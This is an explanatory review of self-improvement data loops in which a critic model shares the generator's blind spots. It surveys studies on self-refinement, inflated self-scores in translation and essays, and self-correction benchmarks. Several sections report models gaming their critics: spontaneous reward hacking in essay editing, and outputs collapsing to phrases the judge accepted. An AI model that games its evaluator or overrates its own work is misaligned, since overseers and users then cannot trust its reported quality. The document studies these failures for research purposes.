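# When the critic shares the generator's blind spots in self-improvement data loops

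## How a data loop works and what a shared blind spot does to it

A data loop produces text, code or answers in bulk with little human labour. One model, the generator, writes outputs, and a critic judges or corrects them. The critic may be another model, a program such as a test suite, or the generator itself under a different prompt. The developers keep the approved or corrected outputs and often train the next version of the generator on them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use such loops because human examples and ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls the process self-improvement only if it runs without continuing human annotation and each round builds on the results of the one before.

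A blind spot is a class of errors that the critic accepts as correct. It is shared when it includes errors that the generator is especially prone to make. The loop keeps these errors in its data, and every figure computed from the critic's verdicts counts them as successes. Exposing them requires a held-out check, which is a measure of correctness that the loop never uses, such as hidden tests or human ratings.

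### The steps of the loop

A round starts with a batch of tasks, say 10,000 programming problems. The generator writes one or more answers to each. The critic judges every answer, usually without a reference solution, since a team with reference solutions for every task would compare the answers against those instead. The loop discards rejected answers or sends them back with comments for another attempt, and it stores accepted ones. After one or more rounds, the developers train the generator on the stored answers, and the new generator answers the next batch. Some loops skip the training and give the last revision to a user.

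There is good reason to expect this to work, because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) argued this by comparison with mathematical problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. A model that makes a mistake in the fourth line of a calculation may well flag it when prompted to check that line.

A data loop can use the critic's verdict to filter, rank, rewrite or reward answers. Filtering keeps or drops each answer, so an error that passes enters the store unchanged. Ranking picks the candidate the critic scores highest, so a blind spot becomes more dangerous with more candidates. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of containing an error that the critic scores above any correct answer, the ranking will pick such a candidate from a set of 16 about 81% of the time. Rewriting can repair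 faults but also introduce new ones. Reward is the most forceful use. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm turns verdicts into numbers, then makes outputs that scored above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of critic error in this kind of training, note that one widely used algorithm amplifies whatever the critic accepts, including wrong answers.

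### What a filter lets through

Three rates settle how good filtered data is. The generator's error rate e is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The miss rate m is the share of those errors that the critic accepts. The false-rejection rate f is the share of correct outputs that the critic throws away. Among accepted outputs, the share of errors is

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a critic rejects 10% of the correct ones, leaving 630. If the critic misses 10% of the wrong answers, 30 of them remain, and 4.5% of the kept data is wrong. If it misses half, 150 remain, and 19.2% of the kept data is wrong.

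Each data set is flawless according to the critic that filtered it, because every item in it passed. The lax critic's results look more encouraging, because it accepts 78% of the generator's work while the strict critic accepts 66%.

Filtering has no effect when m equals 1 − f, because wrong answers then pass as often as right ones. The distance from that point is 1 − m − f, known in statistics as Youden's J, which is 0.8 for the strict critic and 0.4 for the lax one. In the theory that Gupta and Joshi review, J also determines how reinforcement learning proceeds when the critic's errors are random. The model improves at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts in no consistent direction when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

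### A good score on other authors' errors

The same critic can be strict on one set of errors and lax on another, so its miss rate, m, depends on which errors it is tested on. Developers usually measure m on a benchmark, a fixed set of right and wrong answers whose errors come from various models or were planted on purpose. If the critic catches nine in ten of those errors, the team takes m to be 0.1 and expects 4.5% bad data. But in the loop, the critic checks the mistakes of one particular generator. If the two models share ancestry or training data, the critic tends to give high scores to the same false steps that the generator tends to produce, and m may be nearer 0.5.

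*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, using six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model wrote them. The statistical analysis adjusted for how lenient each critic was overall and how often each generator's errors fooled critics in general. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. For a critic that misses 10% of other models' errors, these ratios would mean missing between 20% and 49% of its own. That conversion is a rough guide at best, because the models tested were small and very lenient, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average.

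A critic's miss rate can also rise when the critic and generator are unrelated. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested the same inexpensive critic on grade-school mathematics answers from different generators. The critic missed 12% of the errors of a generator with half a billion parameters and 55% of the errors of one with 14 billion. Better generators make subtler mistakes, so testing a critic against last year's generator may reveal little about how well it catches errors from this year's. On a harder problem set, stronger critics reduced the miss rate from 42% to between 5% and 9%, but one of them rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong.

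### Several rounds of revision

A loop that revises outputs needs a slightly richer model than one that only filters them. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, 70% of outputs start out correct, 20% have a flaw the critic can detect, and 10% have a flaw it can't. Each round, the loop revises the outputs with detectable flaws. A revision makes the output correct with probability 0.6, leaves the flaw in place with probability 0.2, and replaces it with an undetectable one with probability 0.2, for instance by hiding a gap in an argument instead of filling it. The critic accepts all other outputs, so the loop leaves them unchanged.

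| Round | Correct | Visibly flawed | Invisibly flawed | Accuracy by the critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 4% | 14% | 96% |
| 2 | 84.4% | 0.8% | 14.8% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 0.2% | 15.0% | 99.8% |
| Limit | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |

Of the outputs that leave the visibly flawed group, three quarters become correct and one quarter become invisibly flawed, so the original 20% splits into 15 and 5. True accuracy rises by 15 points, 12 of them in the first round, and stops rising once the critic finds nothing left to fix. The reported gain is 20 points, and revision produced a third of the remaining errors.

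The critic's miss rate also rises, even though the critic stays the same, because the loop removes only the errors that the critic can catch. The rate starts at one third (10 of 30 errors), reaches 78% after one round, and approaches 100%. A plain filter applied to the same starting outputs would discard those with visible flaws, leaving a smaller data set with a 12.5% error rate. Revision keeps the fifth of the outputs that the filter would discard, but its error rate is somewhat higher.

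Real loops often do worse, because a revision can also break something that worked. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a code-repair experiment forced a revision every round. In one condition, 82.0% of attempts were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. By the third, 16.0% had reached a correct patch and then lost it. A loop with a sensible stopping rule might lose far less. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of loss. If a correct answer survives a round with probability CL, and a wrong one gets fixed with probability CS, accuracy approaches CS / (1 − CL + CS) from any starting point. With CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.2, that is 80%. Curves computed from one round closely fitted measurements over five rounds, though the models tested are now old. Accuracy can therefore level off either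 because breakage cancels repair, as in this theory, or because some errors are never repaired, as in the table, and a flat curve alone doesn't show which.

Loops that train on filtered data have a similar limit. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved this for linear regression, which fits a linear relation to noisy data. The critic has its own estimate of the true coefficients and accepts data points that fit it closely enough. In each round, the model generates data, the critic filters it, and the model refits to what remains. Early rounds improve the model's estimate because filtering removes random scatter. But given enough accepted data, the model's estimate converges on the critic's, even if the critic's is wrong. With a stricter critic, it converges on the same value sooner.

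In a loop run by Rajput and colleagues, the critic greatly underestimated the error rate. They trained a seven-billion-parameter generator, in a single training run, on a stronger model's replacements for the answers that the critic rejected. The critic's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate changed because the training damaged the generator, which left more errors for the critic to miss.

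### Two judges wrong about the same item

How many errors slip past two models depends on their error rates and on how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a claim with probabilities p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

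FA = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% jointly accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. If every error of the better judge is also an error of the other, they jointly accept 5%, the maximum and ten times as much, with both accuracies unchanged. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, joint error is 2.1%.

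The same arithmetic applies to a generator and a critic if a critic error on an item the generator got wrong means accepting the wrong answer. The miss rate is then the joint error rate divided by the generator's error rate. If the generator errs on 10% of items and the critic on 5%, the miss rate is 5% when their errors are independent and 50% when all the critic's errors fall on items the generator got wrong. A developer who knows only the two accuracies cannot determine the miss rate.

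A less correlated critic is not always better. Replacing the critic that errs 5% of the time with a less similar one that errs 15% of the time raises joint error from 2.1% to 2.6%, even though the new correlation is only 0.1.

### Why asking the critic again adds little

One remedy for an unreliable critic is to ask it several times. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − f)/m, which is 9 for the strict critic above (about 3.2 bits of evidence) and 1.8 for the lax one (0.85 bits). If the verdicts were independent, each further acceptance would multiply the odds by the same factor again, and four acceptances from the lax critic would provide slightly more evidence than one from the strict critic.

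If some errors reliably fool the critic, its repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. Errors that survive several checks tend to be the ones likely to pass the next, so each check removes less than the last. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the critic accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones on average. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the surviving answers would be correct. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%. If a share p of the original answers is correct and the critic never catches a fraction b of the errors, no number of checks can raise the share of correct answers among those accepted above p / (p + (1 − p)b). With p = 0.5 and b = 0.1, that ceiling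 is 91%. Han tested the formulas only on simulated data.

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, puts the point in terms of information. Let G be the generator's output, T its correctness and S the critic's verdict. Let Z mark whether the item falls in a region where this family of models tends to fail. Suppose that once G and Z are fixed, the verdict carries no further trace of T. Then

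I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another, here with G already known. The right-hand side does not mention the number of verdicts, and the bound is the same for a hundred critiques as for one. A reader who counts a hundred acceptances as a hundred confirmations grows more confident on no further evidence. In an extreme case, a critic that accepts 99% of wrong answers supplies at most 0.014 bits by accepting one.

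The argument depends mostly on the supposition that the critic has no route to the truth apart from the one it shares with the generator. Brilliant lists execution (running the code), formal proof and retrieval (looking up the fact) as exceptions, and suggests that even a fresh context, without the reasoning that led to the error, may partly break the dependence. How often real self-critique satisfies the supposition is an empirical question.

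*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to loops that train a model. This theorem states that processing data cannot add information about its source. If a model writes its own training data and nothing external selects or corrects it, the next model cannot have more information about the task than the last. An external signal raises this limit by the amount of task information it provides beyond what the model already has. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reaches the same bound and names external data and ground-truth checks as ways past it. A frozen copy of the original generator is therefore a poor external signal. It may keep the loop stable, but it adds no information that the original generator lacked.

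Even without new information, a closed loop can raise a model's accuracy by making it use what it already knows more consistently. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one case, training a model on its own majority answers raised its score on a set of competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, although it may have seen some of those problems in earlier training. Over longer runs on larger training sets, such self-generated rewards eventually collapsed.

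### Noise, blind spots and over-optimization

When the critic accepts a wrong answer, nothing inside the loop shows why. There are three causes to distinguish, because they call for different remedies.

Random noise is the mildest kind of critic error. A critic that wrongly accepts an answer would reject it on another day, so repetition averages such errors out. Li and colleagues had a model judge score 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each. Only 24% of the responses got identical verdicts on every requirement all 16 times, yet training on this judge's rewards still worked well. Noise can still harm training, though. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when the rewards for 30%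 of the questions were reversed.

When the critic shares the generator's blind spot, it accepts the same error every time, and the generator makes many such errors even when nothing encourages them. A critic can also miss errors consistently because it lacks the information needed to detect them. In the repair loops of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), when the judge could not see the material that the work had to conform to, results ended up worse than at the start on two of three collections and no better on the third. A more capable judge did not make up for the missing material.

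Over-optimization means pushing a score so hard that it rises while the quality it is meant to measure does not. It requires a critic that misses some error, but the generator need not have been prone to that error beforehand. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using long sums with decimals. They rigged an otherwise perfect critic to accept any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the generator learned to open with it and still did the calculation, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a cleanly trained model. When the word was "python", the generator learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. The critic's false-acceptance rate at the start did not predict collapse, which occurred even where that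 rate was very low.

### Evidence that separates the causes

Every useful test needs a set of outputs that a held-out check has shown to be wrong. The test that takes the least work is to run the critic twice on each output. If the two verdicts often differ, the misses are partly random, and more verdicts will help. If they nearly always agree, the misses are systematic. Two verdicts per item are enough to estimate the correlation, according to Han's analysis, but it takes about 50 to distinguish an error the critic never catches from one it catches 3% of the time.

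When a critic consistently misses certain errors, repeating the check can't establish whether it shares a blind spot with the generator. Jin and colleagues addressed this by comparing how often a critic misses the generator's errors with how often it misses other authors' errors on the same tasks, adjusting for how hard each author's errors are to catch in general. A critic that misses both at the same high rate is either weak or lacks the material it needs. If it catches the errors once it has the missing document or test output, the problem was missing material.

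A shared blind spot by itself lets held-out accuracy rise and then level off, as in the table. When the model over-optimizes against the critic, accuracy often starts to fall while the critic's score keeps climbing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) recorded that pattern in a model trained on its own evaluations, and found that including known answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The accuracy curve alone doesn't always distinguish the two problems, since the "Certainly" run levelled off too. A rising miss rate doesn't always indicate over-optimization either, since the iteration model produces one without any optimization against the critic.

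The accepted errors themselves are better evidence. Over-optimization tends to leave a common surface pattern that was rare in early rounds. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of outputs had shrunk to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. When the pattern is less obvious, rewording the outputs without changing their content can reveal it. In another study they review, rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in the critic's score. If the generator and critic share a misconception, the critic should still accept it after rewording.

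## Ten rounds of self-refinement in translation, writing and mathematics

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of the simplest loop, in which one model does every job. The model writes a draft, criticizes it under a second prompt and rewrites it under a third. Earlier drafts and criticisms stay in the prompt, and the cycle repeats up to four times unless the critic judges the draft good enough sooner. The loop does not train the model. Since the generator and the critic are the same network, a blind spot in one could easily be a blind spot in the other.

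### The gains in Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop on seven tasks with several OpenAI models. GPT-4 improved on all seven, but by very different amounts. In dialogue, judges preferred the refined reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the first draft in 25.4%. When the task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, coverage rose from 15% to 45%. In grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

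In blind evaluations, human raters judged some of the outputs in dialogue and three other tasks. GPT-4 also stood in for human judges, with a reported correlation of 68% to 82% with their preferences. So for GPT-4's own outputs, the same model that had critiqued them also did part of the held-out evaluation, under a different prompt.

Answers in mathematics could be checked independently, which exposed the critic's weakness. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of problems, although about 25% of its first answers were wrong. Even if every complaint concerned a wrong answer, the critic missed at least three quarters of the errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements from mathematics and code optimization. The feedback misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an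 unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

### Self-correction without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some reported gains from self-correction depended on knowing the right answers. Those experiments stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the key. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%.

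The critic in these tests was rejecting good work, whereas a blind spot alone would only have left errors in place. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this, since one prompt asked the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With three prompts that were worded more neutrally, GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics scores after two rounds were within 1.5 points of where they started.

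Huang and colleagues also traced the word-coverage gain to a fault in the comparison. The first prompt in *Self-Refine* didn't clearly require the model to use all the words, but the feedback prompt required it to identify missing ones. With that first prompt, ChatGPT reached 67.0% coverage after refinement. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, first drafts reached 81.8%, and refinement lowered coverage to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came partly from feedback that supplied a requirement the first prompt had left unclear.

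### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far a model's opinion of its own work drifts from the truth. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models: Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. In each of up to ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its current output, rewrote it, and kept the rewrite only if its own score went up. It saw the latest version and feedback but no earlier history. Xu and colleagues define bias as

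Bias = (1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ),

where ŝᵢ is the score the model gives its own output on item i, and sᵢ is the true score. A positive bias means that the model overrates itself.

In the translation task, the models translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A translation starts at 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. For most outputs, the "true" score came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. BLEURT scores were rescaled to match human ratings. Over the ten rounds, the scores that GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose, but the BLEURT scores did not rise to match.

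For Yoruba, a graduate student also rated 50 translations per model from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth, using the reference translations.

| Model | Human score, round 0 → 10 | Own score, round 0 → 10 | Reported bias, round 0 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

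None of the three models' translations measurably improved, yet all three ended up rating their work as nearly perfect. (Gemini's two starting scores differ by 8.4, not by the reported 9.62, so its bias may have grown slightly more than the paper states.)

One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. It gave the age as the number of animals and the recovery as an illness. The human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11. The first rewrite opened with "Currently", called the rats healthy and changed "he added" to "he clarified". The rater scored it −12 and GPT-4 scored it −10. The second rewrite opened with "Presently" and ended with "he elaborated". The rater scored it −11, but GPT-4 found no errors and scored it 0, although both mistakes of meaning remained. Since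 no later rewrite could beat a perfect score, the acceptance rule would have kept both mistakes through any remaining rounds.

GPT-4 fixed the sentence when it had better feedback. Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with InstructScore, a feedback model that can see the reference translation. It reported each error's location, type and severity, but didn't supply the correction. After two rewrites, GPT-4 had the right animals, age and medical history, and the human score was −1. Over five rounds, this feedback also raised the BLEURT scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A team without reference translations couldn't use InstructScore, so the result is best read as a measure of how much the original critic was limiting improvement.

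### Luck, leniency and shared errors

The growth in bias doesn't by itself establish a shared blind spot, because the loop keeps the highest-scoring version so far, which lets lucky scores accumulate. If each rewrite had a one-in-four chance of a perfect score regardless of quality, 94% of sentences would have received one after ten rewrites.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any rewriting. They had Llama 2 translate each Yoruba sentence several times and pick the version it scored highest. The model's bias was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 with the best of 32. Scoring the chosen versions again in fresh calls would show how much of the increase came from scores that were high by chance.

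Luck of this kind can't explain the bias present before the first rewrite, but general leniency or a poor grasp of Yoruba could. A further experiment suggests that the models were especially lenient toward their own errors. Xu and colleagues took an unrelated system's translations of 100 Yoruba sentences and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations, as measured by BLEURT. Paraphrasing lowered the real quality, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements, and bias rose for all three. A critic that was simply lenient would have overrated the original translations too. The mice example also looks like a shared misreading, since GPT-4 misunderstood the sentence when translating it and accepted the same mistake when checking.

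The human evidence is limited to one rater, one language and 50 sentences per round. If the score of a typical sentence shifted by 7 points between versions, the average change would have a standard error of about 1 point. The evaluation could therefore have missed a real improvement of a point or two, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 6.4 points, the gain in GPT-4's scores for its own translations. In the other three languages, the finding rests on BLEURT, which may penalize a good rewrite for moving away from the reference's wording. The rewrites by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini did become more fluent and understandable according to a different automatic metric, so the loop was polishing sentences whose meaning was still wrong.

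### Word lists and mathematics

The same loop produced real gains on a word-coverage task. Xu and colleagues gave the models 100 lists of about 30 words and counted a text as correct only if it included every word. About 40% of GPT-4's first drafts were correct, compared with about 2% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 reached about 20% by the fifth round. Both models then stopped improving, and their self-evaluations had shown much faster progress than they actually made.

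In the early rounds, GPT-4 overrated itself more than GPT-3.5 did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's better drafts, because one or two missing words are harder to notice than ten. Rajput and colleagues' inexpensive critic had the same trouble with stronger generators. But some of the gap may come from the scoring rule. One GPT-4 text has "removing" where the list has "remove", and a strict string match would count that word as missing.

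A shared blind spot is a doubtful explanation here, because a model may overlook a missing word for reasons unrelated to why it left the word out. The critic is just bad at a clerical task. A short program can check for missing words perfectly, so the simplest remedy is to use one.

On 100 competition mathematics problems, bias also grew over the rounds. Xu and colleagues then replaced the critic with a vote among ten more solutions from the same model, and bias still grew. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not those that recur in most of the model's solutions.

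### Essays and shared context

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied essay editing with a much better human check. The study started from 23 human-written college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge for five rounds, using a rubric that scored conventions, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, plus an overall mark. The author and the judge were each given either one or three previous rounds, and the four combinations produced 92 essay histories per model. Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators, all with humanities degrees or jobs teaching humanities, and assigned three to each version of each essay. No annotator saw two versions from the same history.

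GPT-3.5's marks for the original essays were close to the human marks. Its marks then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human marks fell in the last round. The two sets of marks agreed closely only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both kept rising. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human marks trended upward in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 mark each essay without seeing the preceding dialogue. These marks stayed close to the human ones. This judge had the same parameters as the one that gave inflated marks, so a blind spot built into the model can't fully explain the inflation. Seeing the dialogue had made the other judge more generous. The gap between that judge's marks and the human ones was clear when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When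 they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. That fits most of the results, though it's odd that showing one role extra history should help. With only 23 essays per condition, a moderate gap could fail to reach significance. They never paired different models as author and judge, so we can't tell from the experiment how much an unrelated judge would have helped.

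In a sample run printed in the paper, the judge's marks followed changes in the text only loosely. The first rewrite mostly swapped phrases, yet the mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. It reached 9 after the second rewrite, then dropped to 7 after the third, which left the essay practically unchanged.

Shared history can't explain the translation results, because Xu and colleagues' models saw only the latest version. The two studies seem to have found different causes of inflated scores. Using a judge without the earlier history may be enough for an essay, but it won't help a model that misreads the Yoruba text.

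### Larger and newer models

Xu and colleagues found that the bias of the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the two smaller versions kept getting worse. More recent work only roughly supports the idea that larger models do better. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used model critics to guide a search for good machine-learning pipelines, with a random search as the control. A critic with 8 billion parameters did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. On a subset of six, the harm nearly vanished with a 14-billion-parameter critic from another family, but a 70-billion-parameter critic still did worse than random search on five of the six.

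Newer evidence on translation is mixed. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven open models of roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters translated parliamentary speeches between major languages. One round of feedback lowered average quality on an automatic metric from 83.46 to 82.13, and feedback from the translating model itself gave the worst result, 81.40. A second pass without feedback slightly improved the translations, so the criticism caused the decline, though shorter criticism lowered quality less.

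In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with nine models, including GPT-5.2, translating literary texts into languages such as German, Japanese and Chinese. Refinement helped overall. When human raters compared translations directly, 98% of their fluency preferences went to the refined version, but their preferences for faithfulness to the source were much more mixed. When DeepSeek-V3 refined its own translations under a general prompt, an automatic judge scored them 2.6 points higher for fluency and 0.2 lower for accuracy.

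This shows that self-refinement can improve translations. It also repeats, with better models and more raters, the earlier finding that self-refinement improves the wording more reliably than it corrects the meaning. Neither of these newer translation studies compared a model's own scores with human ratings over ten rounds, so how fast the bias grows in current models remains unknown.

Reasoning models can still get worse when they revise. In *Contextual Drag*, a 2026 study of how errors in the context affect reasoning, the open model GPT-OSS-20B gradually lost accuracy over repeated refinements, while a majority vote among independent attempts kept improving. The model was among those most easily misled by wrong drafts in its prompt. As with the essays, removing old attempts from the prompt may be part of the remedy.

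*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every item on a checklist. Over five turns of unaided refinement, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%. Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, when most of their answers still failed.

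When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini the full checklist, without marking which items it had failed, its score rose to 75.8%. Telling it which items it had failed raised the score to 94.7%. The checklists drew on reference answers, so some items may have revealed part of the solution. Even so, much of Gemini's apparent inability to find its own errors came from not knowing what the graders wanted, and a different critic without the checklist might not have known either.

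## Errors a model corrects in others' text but not in its own

A model may leave an error in its own answer that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures how often this happens. The effect matters for data loops because a developer can help a critic catch some of the errors it would otherwise miss by changing where the draft appears in the prompt.

### The same error in two places

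A chat model reads a conversation as a series of labelled messages, some from the user and some from the model itself. Tsui put the same error in either a user message or a model message. In the simplest test, the question was what 1 + 1 is. When the model's own reply began with "The answer is 3", the model ended its turn there without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied that the answer was 2.

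The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind. It also has 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from language models' solutions. For each set, Tsui recorded how often a model went on to reach the right answer, and computed

blind-spot rate = 1 − A(own) / A(user),

where A(own) is the accuracy with the error in the model's reply and A(user) is the accuracy with the error in the user's message. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 99.7%, which gives a rate of 57.2%. Its average over the three sets was 41.4%. Fourteen open models without a reasoning phase averaged 64.5%.

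This rate is zero for a model that never corrects errors, whether in its own text or in others', so despite its name it does not measure how many errors a critic misses. Models also vary widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

A model may correct a user's wrong answer more often than its own because the user's answer invites comment, while nobody asks the model to check its own half-finished reply. A critic in a data loop is always asked to check. To remove this difference, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked the model for an audit every time. They planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated it word for word as a user's message,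 a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory.

On 30 mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected a wrong result that appeared only in its own reasoning. When the result also appeared as a memory entry, the model rejected it 86.7% of the time. Repeating a wrong result under a new label, such as a memory entry, helped significantly for at least one label in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. In a control with another model, repeating the result within the model's own reasoning barely helped, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain.

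Chen and colleagues chose problems on which the models had already failed to correct the planted claim, so these figures don't show how common the failure is. The new labels also hardly changed the final answers, because the models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. The small effect on final answers matters less for a critic, whose job is to point out errors.

### One added word

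Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The average blind-spot rate fell by 89.3%, to about 7%. On the grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% reached when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

"Wait" contains no arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to find most of these mistakes. But it does hint that something is wrong, and every case in this benchmark contains a mistake, so a model that always took the hint would lose no points. Such a model could do harm when the answer is correct, since the prompts that Huang and colleagues used to make models look for problems led them to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

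*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports, somewhat reassuringly, that inserting "Wait" after a correct step led a version of the open model OLMo-3 to change a value no more often than inserting "Next" did. The difference was −1.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0. Model judges nevertheless labelled more of the continuations after "Wait" as revisions, so some of the apparent revisions changed nothing.

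### Errors the models made themselves

Tests with planted errors favour the model, because it could often have solved the problem unaided. Tsui therefore collected wrong answers that three small models had given and showed each model its own in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The table compares two of the models on different kinds of error.

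| Error | Qwen2.5-7B, in own reply | Qwen2.5-7B, in user's message | Llama 3.1 8B, in own reply | Llama 3.1 8B, in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in grade-school solutions | 19.0% | 89.5% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Language models' genuine errors on harder problems | 14.1% | 57.6% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| The model's own errors in mathematics | 0% | 6.4% | 0% | 9.9% |

The last row contains zeros because Tsui selected answers that the model had left wrong. The problems in that row are also harder on average. Without the two most difficult sources, the figures for errors in the user's message rise to 12.5% and 12.4%, still far below those for planted errors.

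Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models knew enough to catch. Some of these recoveries may be luck, because a second attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds no matter where the first attempt appears. On the other hand, a critic that only filters answers may reject errors it can't fix, because it doesn't need to find the right answer.

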